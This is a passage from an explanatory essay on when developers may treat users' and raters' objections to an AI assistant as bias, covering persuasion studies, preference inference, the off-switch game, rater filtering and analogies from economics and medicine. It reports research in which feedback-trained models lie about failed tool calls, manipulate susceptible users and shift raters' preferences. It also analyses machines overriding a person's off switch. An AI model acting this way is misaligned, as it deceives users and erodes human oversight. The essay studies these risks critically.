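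These participants had seen the answers they were judging, so they knew more than people who vote on abstract principles. But nobody had briefed them on the risk that OpenAI later cited when it rejected their view. A deliberative poll would have explained that risk and asked them again. If they had still wanted the change, OpenAI could still have refused it, but it could not have assumed that they had overlooked the risk.

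### Predicting what informed people would say

Deliberation takes a lot of time and money. The political scientists Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus developed a statistical shortcut that needs only one survey, with questions about people's opinions, their background and what they know. In its simplest form, the regression is

opinion = a + b × K + c × D + d × (K × D) + error

K is a person's score on a knowledge quiz, from 0 for the least informed to 1 for the best informed. D is a trait such as age, education or occupation, and real analyses include many such traits. The last coefficient, d, allows the effect of knowledge to vary between groups. After estimating the coefficients, the researcher sets K to 1 for everybody and calculates their likely answers.

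Suppose half of the doubting assistant's users rely on it at work (D = 1), the average quiz score is 0.5 in both halves, and the regression gives

share who reject = 0.60 − 0.30K + 0.10D + 0.10(K × D)

At present, 60% of people who use the assistant at work and 45% of other users reject it, or 52.5% overall. With knowledge (K) set to 1, the predicted rates are 50% and 30%, or 40% overall. Knowledge lowers rejection less among work users, perhaps because they have more to lose from the change.

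In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Bartels applied the method to US presidential elections and estimated that incumbent presidents had done almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Althaus applied the same method to opinions on policy.

The method assumes that people who match on the listed traits differ only in how much they know. This is doubtful. Two nurses of the same age may know different amounts about AI because one enjoys technology, and the effect of her enthusiasm would appear in the regression as an effect of knowledge. A briefing could teach the other nurse the same facts without making her enjoy technology.

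The choice of quiz questions can also determine the prediction. In the survey by Mun and colleagues, people who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting of AI, and frequent users were more accepting. A quiz about ethics could therefore suggest that an informed public would reject a system, while a quiz about everyday features could suggest that it would welcome the same system. A developer can use the method to find groups worth briefing, but the prediction doesn't show what those groups would say afterwards.

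### Information that changed managers' minds

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, gave about 500 US adults with management experience two business cases about using AI, one to hire staff and the other to approve loans. Participants learned from each case that the AI treated men and women unequally. Between the two cases, a third of them read an article arguing that bias in AI is inescapable, another third read one arguing that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces, and the rest read nothing.

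Reading the first article lowered managers' recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.28 standard deviations, and reading the second raised them by 0.19. Both articles were about the same kind of system, and their central claims can both be true. Managers who had read the first also expected more lawsuits over the AI, so some of them may have been protecting their company more than its applicants.

The missing fact was how unequal the existing decisions were. Cowgill and colleagues gave some managers figures from earlier research in which the human process was more unequal than the AI. This raised recommendations by about 0.65 standard deviations, a larger change than either article produced. But managers who had read that bias is inescapable gave the comparison less weight when they had the option to see it. A one-sided argument can therefore affect how people use facts they see later.

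In a second study, Cowgill and colleagues repeated the words of an expert's report in mathematical notation, attributed it to a physicist instead of a sociologist and changed the typesetting. These changes added no new argument, but they lowered recommendations by 0.21 standard deviations when the report opposed the AI and raised them by 0.27 when the report favoured it.

A larger experiment shows that two accurate briefings can have very different effects. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom in November 2025. Each watched a two-minute video about research on AI's productivity benefits, research on job losses or, in the control group, neutral facts about AI companies.

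The video on job losses lowered managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who saw it scored below the control group's average. They also planned to employ fewer people, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they weren't simply choosing workers over machines. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the evidence made managers want to keep things as they were. Their reluctance to change could reflect status quo bias, or a sensible decision to wait when the future looks less certain.

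The productivity video had no significant average effect, though it increased support among managers whose teams made little use of AI. More than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, and many had probably heard the video's message before. Someone whose opinion doesn't change after a briefing may therefore have already known the facts, so the developer should test people's knowledge first.

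A company could report that informed managers turn against AI if it showed them only the job-loss video, or that information makes no difference if it showed them only the other. To describe what informed managers think, someone would have to show them both videos, and no group in the experiment saw both.

### When informing becomes persuading

Talking with a chatbot is an easy way to inform people because it can respond to each person's own objection. It can also change opinions considerably. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Chatbots arguing for candidates in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points.

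*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. The models persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A user who drops her objection after such a conversation may be less well informed than before, even if the conversation looked informative.

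Even an accurate conversation leaves some doubt about why people changed their minds. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had an AI discuss claims of election fraud with 1,802 Republicans who believed them. One version tailored its arguments to the evidence people gave, and another to their values. Both reduced belief in the claims, and their effects did not differ significantly. Moving people towards the accurate answer was a gain because election fraud is a factual question. But whether a machine should express doubt is partly a question of values, so a similar change of mind wouldn't show that anyone had corrected a mistake.

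A developer can reduce this risk by having the AI ask questions instead of arguing. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,173 Americans deliberated in 391 small groups. Some had first talked to a chatbot that helped them think through their own views without steering them. Their discussions were 0.31 standard deviations better than those of people who had done no such preparation, and 0.27 better than those of people who had reflected alone. The chatbot users also reported a deeper understanding of opposing reasons. The gain was greatest in groups that disagreed.

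AI can also summarise a group's views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a group writes an opinion, and the system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and picks the one with the best overall support. Members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it. In tests with 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and group members' views tended to converge. An analysis of the wording found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

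A group statement can include a minority view and still understate it. Suppose four people want an AI judge with human oversight and a fifth wants no AI judges at all. All five might endorse "AI judges need strong human oversight", because the fifth prefers it to a statement with no limits. A developer who read only the agreed text would count her as a supporter of AI judges. She should be able to attach a dissent in her own words, and the developer should ask for her private view again afterwards.

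### Briefings that opponents accept

The companies in the Stanford forums sell the kinds of products participants discussed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, the announcement of a 2026 symposium, lists the "obstacles people face in adopting AI" among its subjects. An organiser who sees refusal as an obstacle could easily write a briefing that persuades people to accept AI. The forums did have outside reviewers, including the Center for Democracy and Technology for the agents forum, and did report that some objections grew. Still, a fifth of participants in the glasses forum agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group.

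A stronger safeguard is to have committed opponents agree on the briefing before anyone else sees it. For the doubting assistant, people who dislike the hedges and people who like them would each choose the facts they consider most important. Each side could challenge the other's claims, and where they couldn't agree, the briefing would give both versions. It should include error rates for both the old assistant and the new one, since managers in the first experiment lacked that comparison. Both sides' arguments should have the same length and format.

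The second safeguard is to check whether supporters also change their minds. Suppose 60% of 200 participants reject the doubting assistant at first, and the following shares change sides by the second survey.

| First answer | Changed sides after the briefing | Changed sides in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 30% | 15% |
| Accept | 10% | 10% |

After the briefing, 36 of the 120 objectors switch to accepting and 8 of the 80 supporters switch to rejecting, so rejection falls from 60% to 46%. At the control group's switching rates, it would have fallen to 55% without the briefing. The briefing therefore accounts for nine of the 14 points, all from objectors.

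The facts may favour the assistant, or the briefing may have left out whatever would have worried a supporter. To find out which, the developer can give a new sample a briefing written by objectors and checked for accuracy in the same way. If supporters now change their minds and objectors don't, the first result mostly reflected who had chosen the facts.

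## How treating refusal as error can override legitimate dissent

Any of the tests described so far can lead a developer to decide that a refusal was a mistake. Sometimes the developer is right, but the judgment depends partly on a view of what the person ought to want, which can't be derived from data about her choices.

### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose the developer runs the swapped-default experiment many times with one user, and the user always keeps whichever assistant she currently has, whether it's the old one or the doubting one. She may want the assistant that gives better answers but be swayed by status quo bias. Or she may want continuity and choose correctly every time. Both explanations predict all her choices, including the refusal that worried the developer, so more trials won't show which is right.

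Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. Then

behaviour = p(R)

For any behaviour and any R, some planner makes this equation true, so a developer could know what the user would do in every possible situation and still not know what the user wants.

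Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found that three absurd explanations come close to being the simplest possible:

- She wants nothing, and acts as she does by reflex.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment.
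- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to state how strong each bias is and when it operates. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay, and a full explanation would have to cover why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity can't even be used to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, because reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly any longer.

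The result assumes a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. However, the equation alone establishes the basic point that anyone who calls a choice biased has added a judgement about what counts as an error. People differ in those judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, in which people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

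### What narrows the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong. These judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones, combined with enough data, will settle the rest.

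Some shared assumptions are easy to accept, such as that hardly anyone consistently picks what she most wants to avoid, or that it shouldn't matter to a rater whether an answer appears on the left or the right. It is much more controversial to assume that it shouldn't matter which assistant she already has, since Cohen denies this in his defence of existing things. Goldin and Reck's method needs the related assumption that a default doesn't change what people want. Shared assumptions therefore help least in disputes about status quo bias itself.

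Evidence about how someone decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident. These goals are exact opposites, but either would lead her to call. Someone who could see the steps of her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had, provided the steps meant what they seemed to mean.

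A developer can't read a user's mind, but can ask what she looked at and watch her in other situations. If Alice also calls after seeing that Bob's hand is weaker, she probably wants the money. Even this inference assumes she wants the same thing in both rounds.

### Deciding whether to listen

Misjudging how often people err can remove any reason to listen to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, propose the action and let her stop it, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

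Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. If the person never errs, she allows it only when it is good, so

acting = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

deferring = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Now suppose she errs with probability ε, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Then

deferring = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 10 × ε = 8 − 10ε

Deferring and acting are both worth 6 when her error rate, ε, is 0.2. A machine that estimates ε at 0.3 calculates that deferring is worth 5, so it acts without her. If her true error rate is 0.1, deferring was worth 7, and the machine chose the worse option. Bad actions also go ahead in 20% of cases instead of 2%.

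More generally, if an action is good with probability g and the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring to a person beats acting when the person's error rate, ε, is less than 1 − g, the chance that acting would be a mistake. A machine that overestimates g can therefore override people it should defer to, just as it would if it underestimated their judgment. If it puts g at 0.95 when it is really 0.8, it ignores anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent like this will be hard to correct.

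A developer can easily overestimate ε by counting every refusal as an error. In 100 proposals, the person with a 10% error rate stops 8 good actions and 18 bad ones. Counted this way, the person's error rate appears to be 26%, above the 20% limit, so the machine stops deferring to her even though 18 of her 26 refusals were right.

The formula also overstates the harm from status quo bias, which makes people refuse good changes but gives them no reason to allow bad ones. If her only errors are wrongful refusals, deferring is worth 8 − 8ε, and the machine should defer to her as long as she stops fewer than a quarter of the good actions.

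Some people should not control a machine's off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their model to any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics, which a designer still has to estimate.

In the game, only the results of the action have value. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, as a result, a robot that best served a person's preferences would take control away from her if she were irrational. They acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination. Suppose having the final say is worth 2 to her in itself. Deferring is then worth 10 − 10ε, and the limit on her error rate doubles to 40%. A user with a principled objection to machines acting without permission may care more about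 having the final say than about any particular action.

### Dissent that looks like noise

Developers can override dissent when they prepare training data, without examining the objections. Ghafouri and colleagues write that, in current practice, reward models learn to predict the majority label, and developers filter out or downweight items on which raters strongly disagree. They also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

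Some common filters are built on the assumption that dissent is error. MACE, for example, models each rater as either giving the correct answer or spamming, meaning answering without doing the work. This makes sense for questions such as whether a photograph shows a cat, but an honest rater with an unusual view of whether a joke is offensive can look like a spammer. Other filters score raters by how often they agree with everyone else.

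*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on two datasets with known spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers, had answered 16 questions about their experiences of that work. On the workers' survey, no filter identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful language data, two filters did slightly better, but only when they removed very few people.

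The filters failed because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the recognisable spammers tended to repeat the same answer. A spammer who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people more often than a careful dissenter does. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest raters.

Treating the majority's label as the truth causes a similar loss. If ten of 100 raters belong to the group that a joke mocks, the label can still be "harmless" even if all ten object. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), earlier work found that modelling the targeted group's ratings recovers information that the majority vote discards.

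*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares five ways of handling disagreement when training a model to be less toxic.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| Their average | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only items on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

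Requiring full agreement may have done badly partly because it leaves fewer items to learn from. That can't explain the gap between the average and the majority's rating, because both can use the same items. If a third of raters objected, the average reflects their objection, which a majority label hides. But lower toxicity doesn't prove that the model served the dissenters well, since they may have objected to something else.

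### Rewards for changing the rater

A system can also earn better ratings by changing the people who give them. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Bob at first gives a rating of −100 when he is shown conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates them at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings loses 100 on the first showing, recovers it on the second and is ahead by the third. Bob ends up content with an outcome that would originally have appalled him.

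Using only Bob's initial ratings would avoid this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Using only his final ratings gives the system even more freedom to change him. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF most resembles this last case, because people judge answers after reading them, when flattery or an air of authority may already have swayed them.

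The numbers don't show whether the influence is bad, because they could equally describe Bob hating his first piano lessons and later loving to play. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Correcting people's biases falls under a rule that gives one set of preferences priority, so someone has to decide which set is right. A developer who has already classed an objection as status quo bias will probably choose the later preferences and count the user's change of mind as a success.

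Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If the model had reported the error honestly, users would have complained, and the developer could have used those complaints.

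In simulated therapy conversations, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users, even when they made up only 2% of users, while treating the others properly. Using another AI to filter out problematic conversations helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users' descriptions hinted at how gullible they were, so susceptible real users would probably be harder to identify.

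Evidence about human raters is less clear because Chandna and colleagues found flaws in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Chandna and colleagues still say that training on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid raters, has led production systems to mislead people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users.

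*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any single shift. This would at least stop a developer from treating every change of mind as progress. The limits need a suitable baseline, such as the influence of a human tutor when the system is teaching. A strict limit could block a good lesson as well as manipulation.

### The search for an inner rational self

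Economists have had a similar dispute about correcting people's choices. They have traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which they assume are stable and don't depend on context. When experiments contradicted this assumption, many economists treated the deviations as mistakes and tried to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. They object that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

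A developer could try to find the real preference of the user who always keeps the current assistant by subtracting the effect of the default from her choices. But she may have no preference between the assistants once that effect is removed. She could understand both perfectly and like each for different reasons, without any rule of logic that determines which she should like more. If the developer then announces what she "really" wants, the developer is inventing a preference for her.

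*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sets out four principles behind attempts to define people's welfare. Two of them conflict when a person chooses the old assistant in one context and the new one in another. Consumer sovereignty gives authority to her own choices. Normative context-independence requires that what is good for her stay the same when only the context changes. A developer therefore can't fully respect both.

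Defenders of purification say it doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. For example, a user might say she wants to catch errors in her work, believe that the assistant's hedges show her where they are, and still reject the assistant for hedging. The conflict is among her own attitudes, so the developer can point it out without claiming to know her true self. But coherence doesn't determine how she should resolve it, because she could either accept the hedges or decide that catching every error matters less to her than pleasant reading.

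### What a fully informed self would want

A developer might say, "She would accept the doubting assistant if she knew what we know." This resembles the full-information account in philosophy. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes the account as holding that a person's good is roughly whatever she would choose for her own life if she fully grasped her situation and the lives open to her, in imagination as well as intellect.

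Rosati doubts that this informed self would have any authority over the actual person. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) explains her argument that the account identifies people with their current motivations, although their ideals may conflict with those motivations. Suppose a student is lazy about checking facts but wants to change. If she were fully informed but just as lazy, she might want an assistant that marks every doubtful claim for her. Her wish to change could still give her a good reason to refuse it. Beaulieu defends the account by counting people's ideals among their motivations, so that their informed selves would consider those ideals too.

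David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether anyone could have the required knowledge. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But a sheltered life feels as it does partly because the person living it doesn't know the alternatives, so an adviser who remembers them can't experience it that way. *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Sobel's paper, includes the point that supporters of such accounts typically think the ideal response makes something good for a person, rather than merely detecting that it is. If so, a developer who guesses at that response has no separate fact about the person's good to check the guess against.

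These doubts apply less to giving a real user a fair briefing. She keeps her own ideals, compares two assistants instead of whole lives, and can still say no. A developer who skips the briefing and predicts her answer relies only on the imagined adviser.

### Why some correction is unavoidable

Taking every choice at face value doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that people never err. Armstrong and Mindermann's result counts against that assumption as much as against any claim of bias. People's choices can also conflict, so an assistant may have to override one to respect another. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

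People also approve of things they later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude to find ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over value judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

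In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". A developer who trained only on users' approval ratings would produce more of these messages. Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant, in which case some of the approval would be sincere.

Users don't regret every mistake, though. In another group of about 50 cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories and other distortions that the AI had endorsed, and most continued to believe them. So a user's later approval can't by itself justify a correction, since the system may have produced that approval.

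Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, unambiguous desirability. A system may influence someone only if her present self and every future self that could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system. This standard rules out the conspiracy theories because Bob's original self would object, however happy he later becomes. Helping a user notice her own errors could meet it if she asked for the help and is still glad of it months later. The standard is often so strict that it allows only inaction, because one dissenting version of the person is enough to block a change. But it prevents a developer from using approval that the system itself will create to justify overriding an objection today.

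## Deciding what to do with an objection

A developer can rarely be certain that an objection comes from bias, but still has to choose which version of the assistant to release. The right choice depends on how likely bias is and on which mistake would do more harm.

### The cost of each error

Let p be the probability that an objection to the doubting assistant rests on bias. Suppose that overriding a sound objection is k times as bad as giving in to a biased one. If giving in to a bias costs 1, the expected costs are

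overriding = k × (1 − p)

giving in = p

Overriding an objection does less expected harm than deferring to it only when the probability of bias, p, is greater than k / (k + 1), where k is how many times worse it is to override a sound objection than to defer to a biased one. If overriding a sound objection is five times as bad, the developer should override only when p exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

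| Harm of overriding a sound objection, relative to giving in to a bias | Override only if the probability of bias exceeds |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% |
| Equally bad (as in the off-switch game) | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 67% |
| Five times as bad | 83% |
| Twenty times as bad | 95% |

The ratio k varies by decision. If the hedges may be in the wrong places, k should be high, because misplaced hedges could mislead every user and the developer would already have dismissed the people reporting the problem. If trials have shown that the hedges in medical answers are accurate, giving in to the objection would remove warnings that users need, and k could be below 1. The developer should set k before testing anyone, so that a manager who wants to release the new version can't pick whichever ratio allows it.

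If an objection makes a factual claim, it is better to check the claim than to investigate whether the person is biased, because a biased person can still be right. For example, someone who always defends the current assistant may complain that the new one hedges on correct answers. The developer can test this by checking the answers.

### Combining the tests

Suppose informed objectors fail a given test 20% of the time and biased ones fail it 70% of the time. A failure multiplies the odds of bias by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and a pass multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. If bias and informed objection are equally likely at the start, one failure raises the probability of bias to 3.5 / 4.5, or 78%. That isn't enough to override the objection when the threshold is 83%, but two independent failures raise the probability to about 92%, which is above the threshold.

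| Results, starting from even odds | Probability of bias |
|---|---|
| One failure | 78% |
| Two failures | 92% |
| One failure and one pass | 57% |
| Two failures and three passes | 39% |

A developer has to count the tests an objector passes as well as the ones they fail. Overriding everyone who failed at least one of five independent tests would dismiss 67% of informed objectors. The share of objections that are biased to begin with also matters. If it is only one in five, two failures raise the probability of bias to just 75%.

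These calculations assume that failing one test doesn't make an informed objector more likely to fail the next, which is rarely true. Being tired or reading in a second language may cause a rater to fail both the comprehension check and the repeat check. Economists face this problem in stated preference surveys, which ask people what they would choose or pay. Johnston and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, warn that the same unobserved factors may influence people's answers to both the main and follow-up questions.

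Suppose that, among objectors who fail the first test, 60% of the informed ones and 80% of the biased ones also fail the second. The second failure then multiplies the odds of bias by only 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33, and the probability of bias after two failures is 82%. The developer who calculated 92% would have wrongly overridden the objection.

The failure rates are mostly unknown as well. If informed objectors actually fail 40% of the time instead of 20%, two independent failures give only a 75% probability of bias. To measure the rates, a developer would need people already known to be informed or biased, and the tests exist because nobody knows who is which. A developer could partly solve this by deliberately misplacing some hedges and running the tests on raters who correctly complain about them, which would show how often people with a sound objection fail. It is harder to find a group whose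 objections are certainly biased, because a person who rejects well-placed hedges may have another good reason.

The percentages are therefore better for exposing weak evidence than for making the decision automatically. A workable procedure is as follows.

1. Set the cost ratio, and write down which results would justify overriding.
2. Ask for the reason, and check any factual claim in it.
3. Choose the tests that bear on that reason.
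4. Give the same tests to people who accept the behaviour.
5. Combine the results, counting tests that could fail for the same reason as little more than one.
6. If the probability of bias is below the threshold, treat the objection as informed. If it is above, look for a way to proceed without overriding anyone.
7. Publish the results with and without the people who failed.

### Refusals to pay in environmental surveys

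Environmental economists have long had to decide which refusals to count. In contingent valuation, they ask people how much they would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner lake. Some people say zero because they don't value the lake or can't afford to pay. Others give a protest response, which rejects the question or its terms. They may value the lake highly but think the polluter should pay. Researchers usually ask people who say zero for their reasons, then often drop the protests from the analysis.

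*Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) analysed 254 samples from 157 studies. Protests made up 17.7% of responses on average and 59% in the most extreme sample. *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies* (Rankin and Robinson, 2018) reports that protests made up 50% to 73% of all zero answers in several studies.

Dropping so many people can make a proposal look much more popular. *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems* reports a survey in which 53.5% of 213 residents voted to pay for controlling invasive species, 8.0% voted no and 16.4% gave a protest no. The rest didn't know. Among those who voted yes or no, support is 69% if protesters are counted and 87% if they are dropped. Only 4.3% of lake association members protested, so excluding protests removes a much larger share of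 the general public than of people with a special interest in lakes.

The effect of excluding protesters on the average payment is harder to predict. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 people in Germany how much extra they would pay for meat and eggs if farmers treated the animals better. Excluding people who answered zero and gave a protest reason raised the average for giving pigs more space from €2.89 to €3.09 per kilogram of pork. But Frey and Pirscher cite another study in which including protesters raised the average by 46%.

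Researchers also disagree about what counts as a protest. *The Economic Value of the Greater Montreal Blue Network (Quebec, Canada)* describes a survey that excluded 124 people for giving protest reasons. The most common reason was that the money should go first to priorities such as health care. Rankin and Robinson cite a study that accepted a zero as a genuine valuation of zero when people gave a very similar reason, that society has more important problems than protecting plants and animals. Frey and Pirscher found that 8.7% of their participants were protesters when they counted only people who offered nothing, and 32.3% when they also counted protesters who offered money.

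Researchers have a reasonable case for excluding protests when they want to estimate what a lake is worth to people. A person who writes zero because she thinks polluters should pay hasn't stated the lake's value to her. But the remaining answers can't show whether the public accepts the plan, because the researchers have removed people for rejecting its terms. For example, *Valuing an urban marathon as a public sport service* excluded 180 of 1,250 respondents as protesters, some because they didn't trust the local government to carry out the plan. If the government has a poor record, that distrust is an informed reason to vote against giving it money.

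Critics therefore argue that excluding protesters silences dissent. Rankin and Robinson conclude that protesters are unlikely to be representative of the population, so removing them leaves an unrepresentative sample. Frey and Pirscher reject deletion because many protesters have moral reasons. In their survey, 20.8% of the answers from people who combined a zero with a protest reason said that animal welfare is a moral question that money can't regulate. They also conclude that protests aren't irrational, but their evidence is limited. Their test wouldn't detect status quo bias, because they counted an answer as irrational only if the person admitted to guessing, found the question too hard or wanted more information.

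Protest can also look like status quo bias. *Choosing not to choose*, a meta-analysis of environmental choice experiments, found a smaller status quo effect in studies that excluded protest responses. Some of the difference probably arises automatically, because protesters often choose "no change" and excluding them removes those choices. But a developer who estimates the status quo constant without asking people for their reasons may mistake protest for bias.

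A developer can apply the same distinction to raters. Suppose a rater comparing two answers to a legal question writes that no machine should give legal advice. Her vote is poor evidence about which answer is clearer, so the developer can leave it out when judging clarity. The developer should still count her objection when deciding whether to offer legal advice at all.

### Refusing medical treatment

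In medicine, a competent patient's refusal stands even if her doctors think it foolish. England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires others to presume that a person can make a decision unless someone establishes that she can't. Before treating her as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her, and they can't treat her as unable merely because her decision is unwise. The Act's official notes say that a person who is able to decide has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions".

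A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of four things:

- understand the relevant information, after someone has explained it in a way that suits her;
- remember it for long enough to decide;
- use or weigh it in deciding;
- communicate her decision by any means.

The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* call this a functional test because it examines how a person decides. Ordinary status quo bias would not be enough to show that someone lacks capacity. A mentally healthy patient who understands that a new drug is better but still prefers her old one can refuse the new one, even if her doctor is sure she is refusing out of habit. The 83% threshold therefore protects people much less than the medical rule does, because it lets a developer override someone for being biased.

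The Act's standard of proof is lower, though. A court decides on the balance of probabilities whether someone more likely than not lacks capacity. The Act protects people mainly by requiring others to prove the lack of capacity, and to help the person make the decision before concluding that she can't. Even when a person lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must consider her wishes, beliefs and values, and whether something less restrictive of her rights and freedom would achieve the purpose as effectively.

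The main dispute is whether riskier refusals should require more competence. An English judgment, *Re T*, held that "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that argued for or against this idea. Twenty-two supported requiring greater ability for riskier decisions, 12 supported keeping the required ability the same but requiring stronger evidence that the patient has it, and seven supported neither.

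Supporters argue that a higher standard balances a patient's freedom against her welfare. If a patient is choosing between two similar antibiotics, wrongly accepting her decision does little harm. If she is refusing life support, the same error could kill her. Supporters also point out that clinicians already work this way. The interview study *Difficult Capacity Cases* describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. One assessor judged her unable to decide what to eat. After a therapist found that the risk of choking was lower than people had thought, a psychiatrist judged that she could decide. Other support may also have helped her, but the case illustrates how an assessment of a person's ability to decide can depend on the level of risk.

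Critics think the higher standard could lead to paternalism. If doctors can raise it until a patient fails, the promise to respect competent refusals protects nobody. It also seems to allow a patient to be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, although both decisions rely on the same understanding. One reply is that a risky refusal may justify checking her competence, but if she then fails, her consent doesn't count either. This is close to the rule of symmetry for AI tests.

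Part of the disagreement is about what "competence" means. Berens and Kim found that 16 of the 17 publications that let outside factors affect competence supported the higher standard, while none of the nine that based competence only on a person's abilities did.

For a developer, demanding more evidence is safer than making the tests harder. The pass mark then stays the same for everyone, and the cost ratio determines how sure the developer must be before overriding an objection. Some philosophers doubt that the two approaches differ much in practice. A developer could also still manipulate the ratio, which is another reason to set it in advance.

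### Choices short of overriding

The duty to consider less restrictive choices is easy to apply to AI systems, because a developer can often offer different versions to different people. Five choices are worth trying before a developer overrides an objection.

| Choice | Objections it suits | Main weakness |
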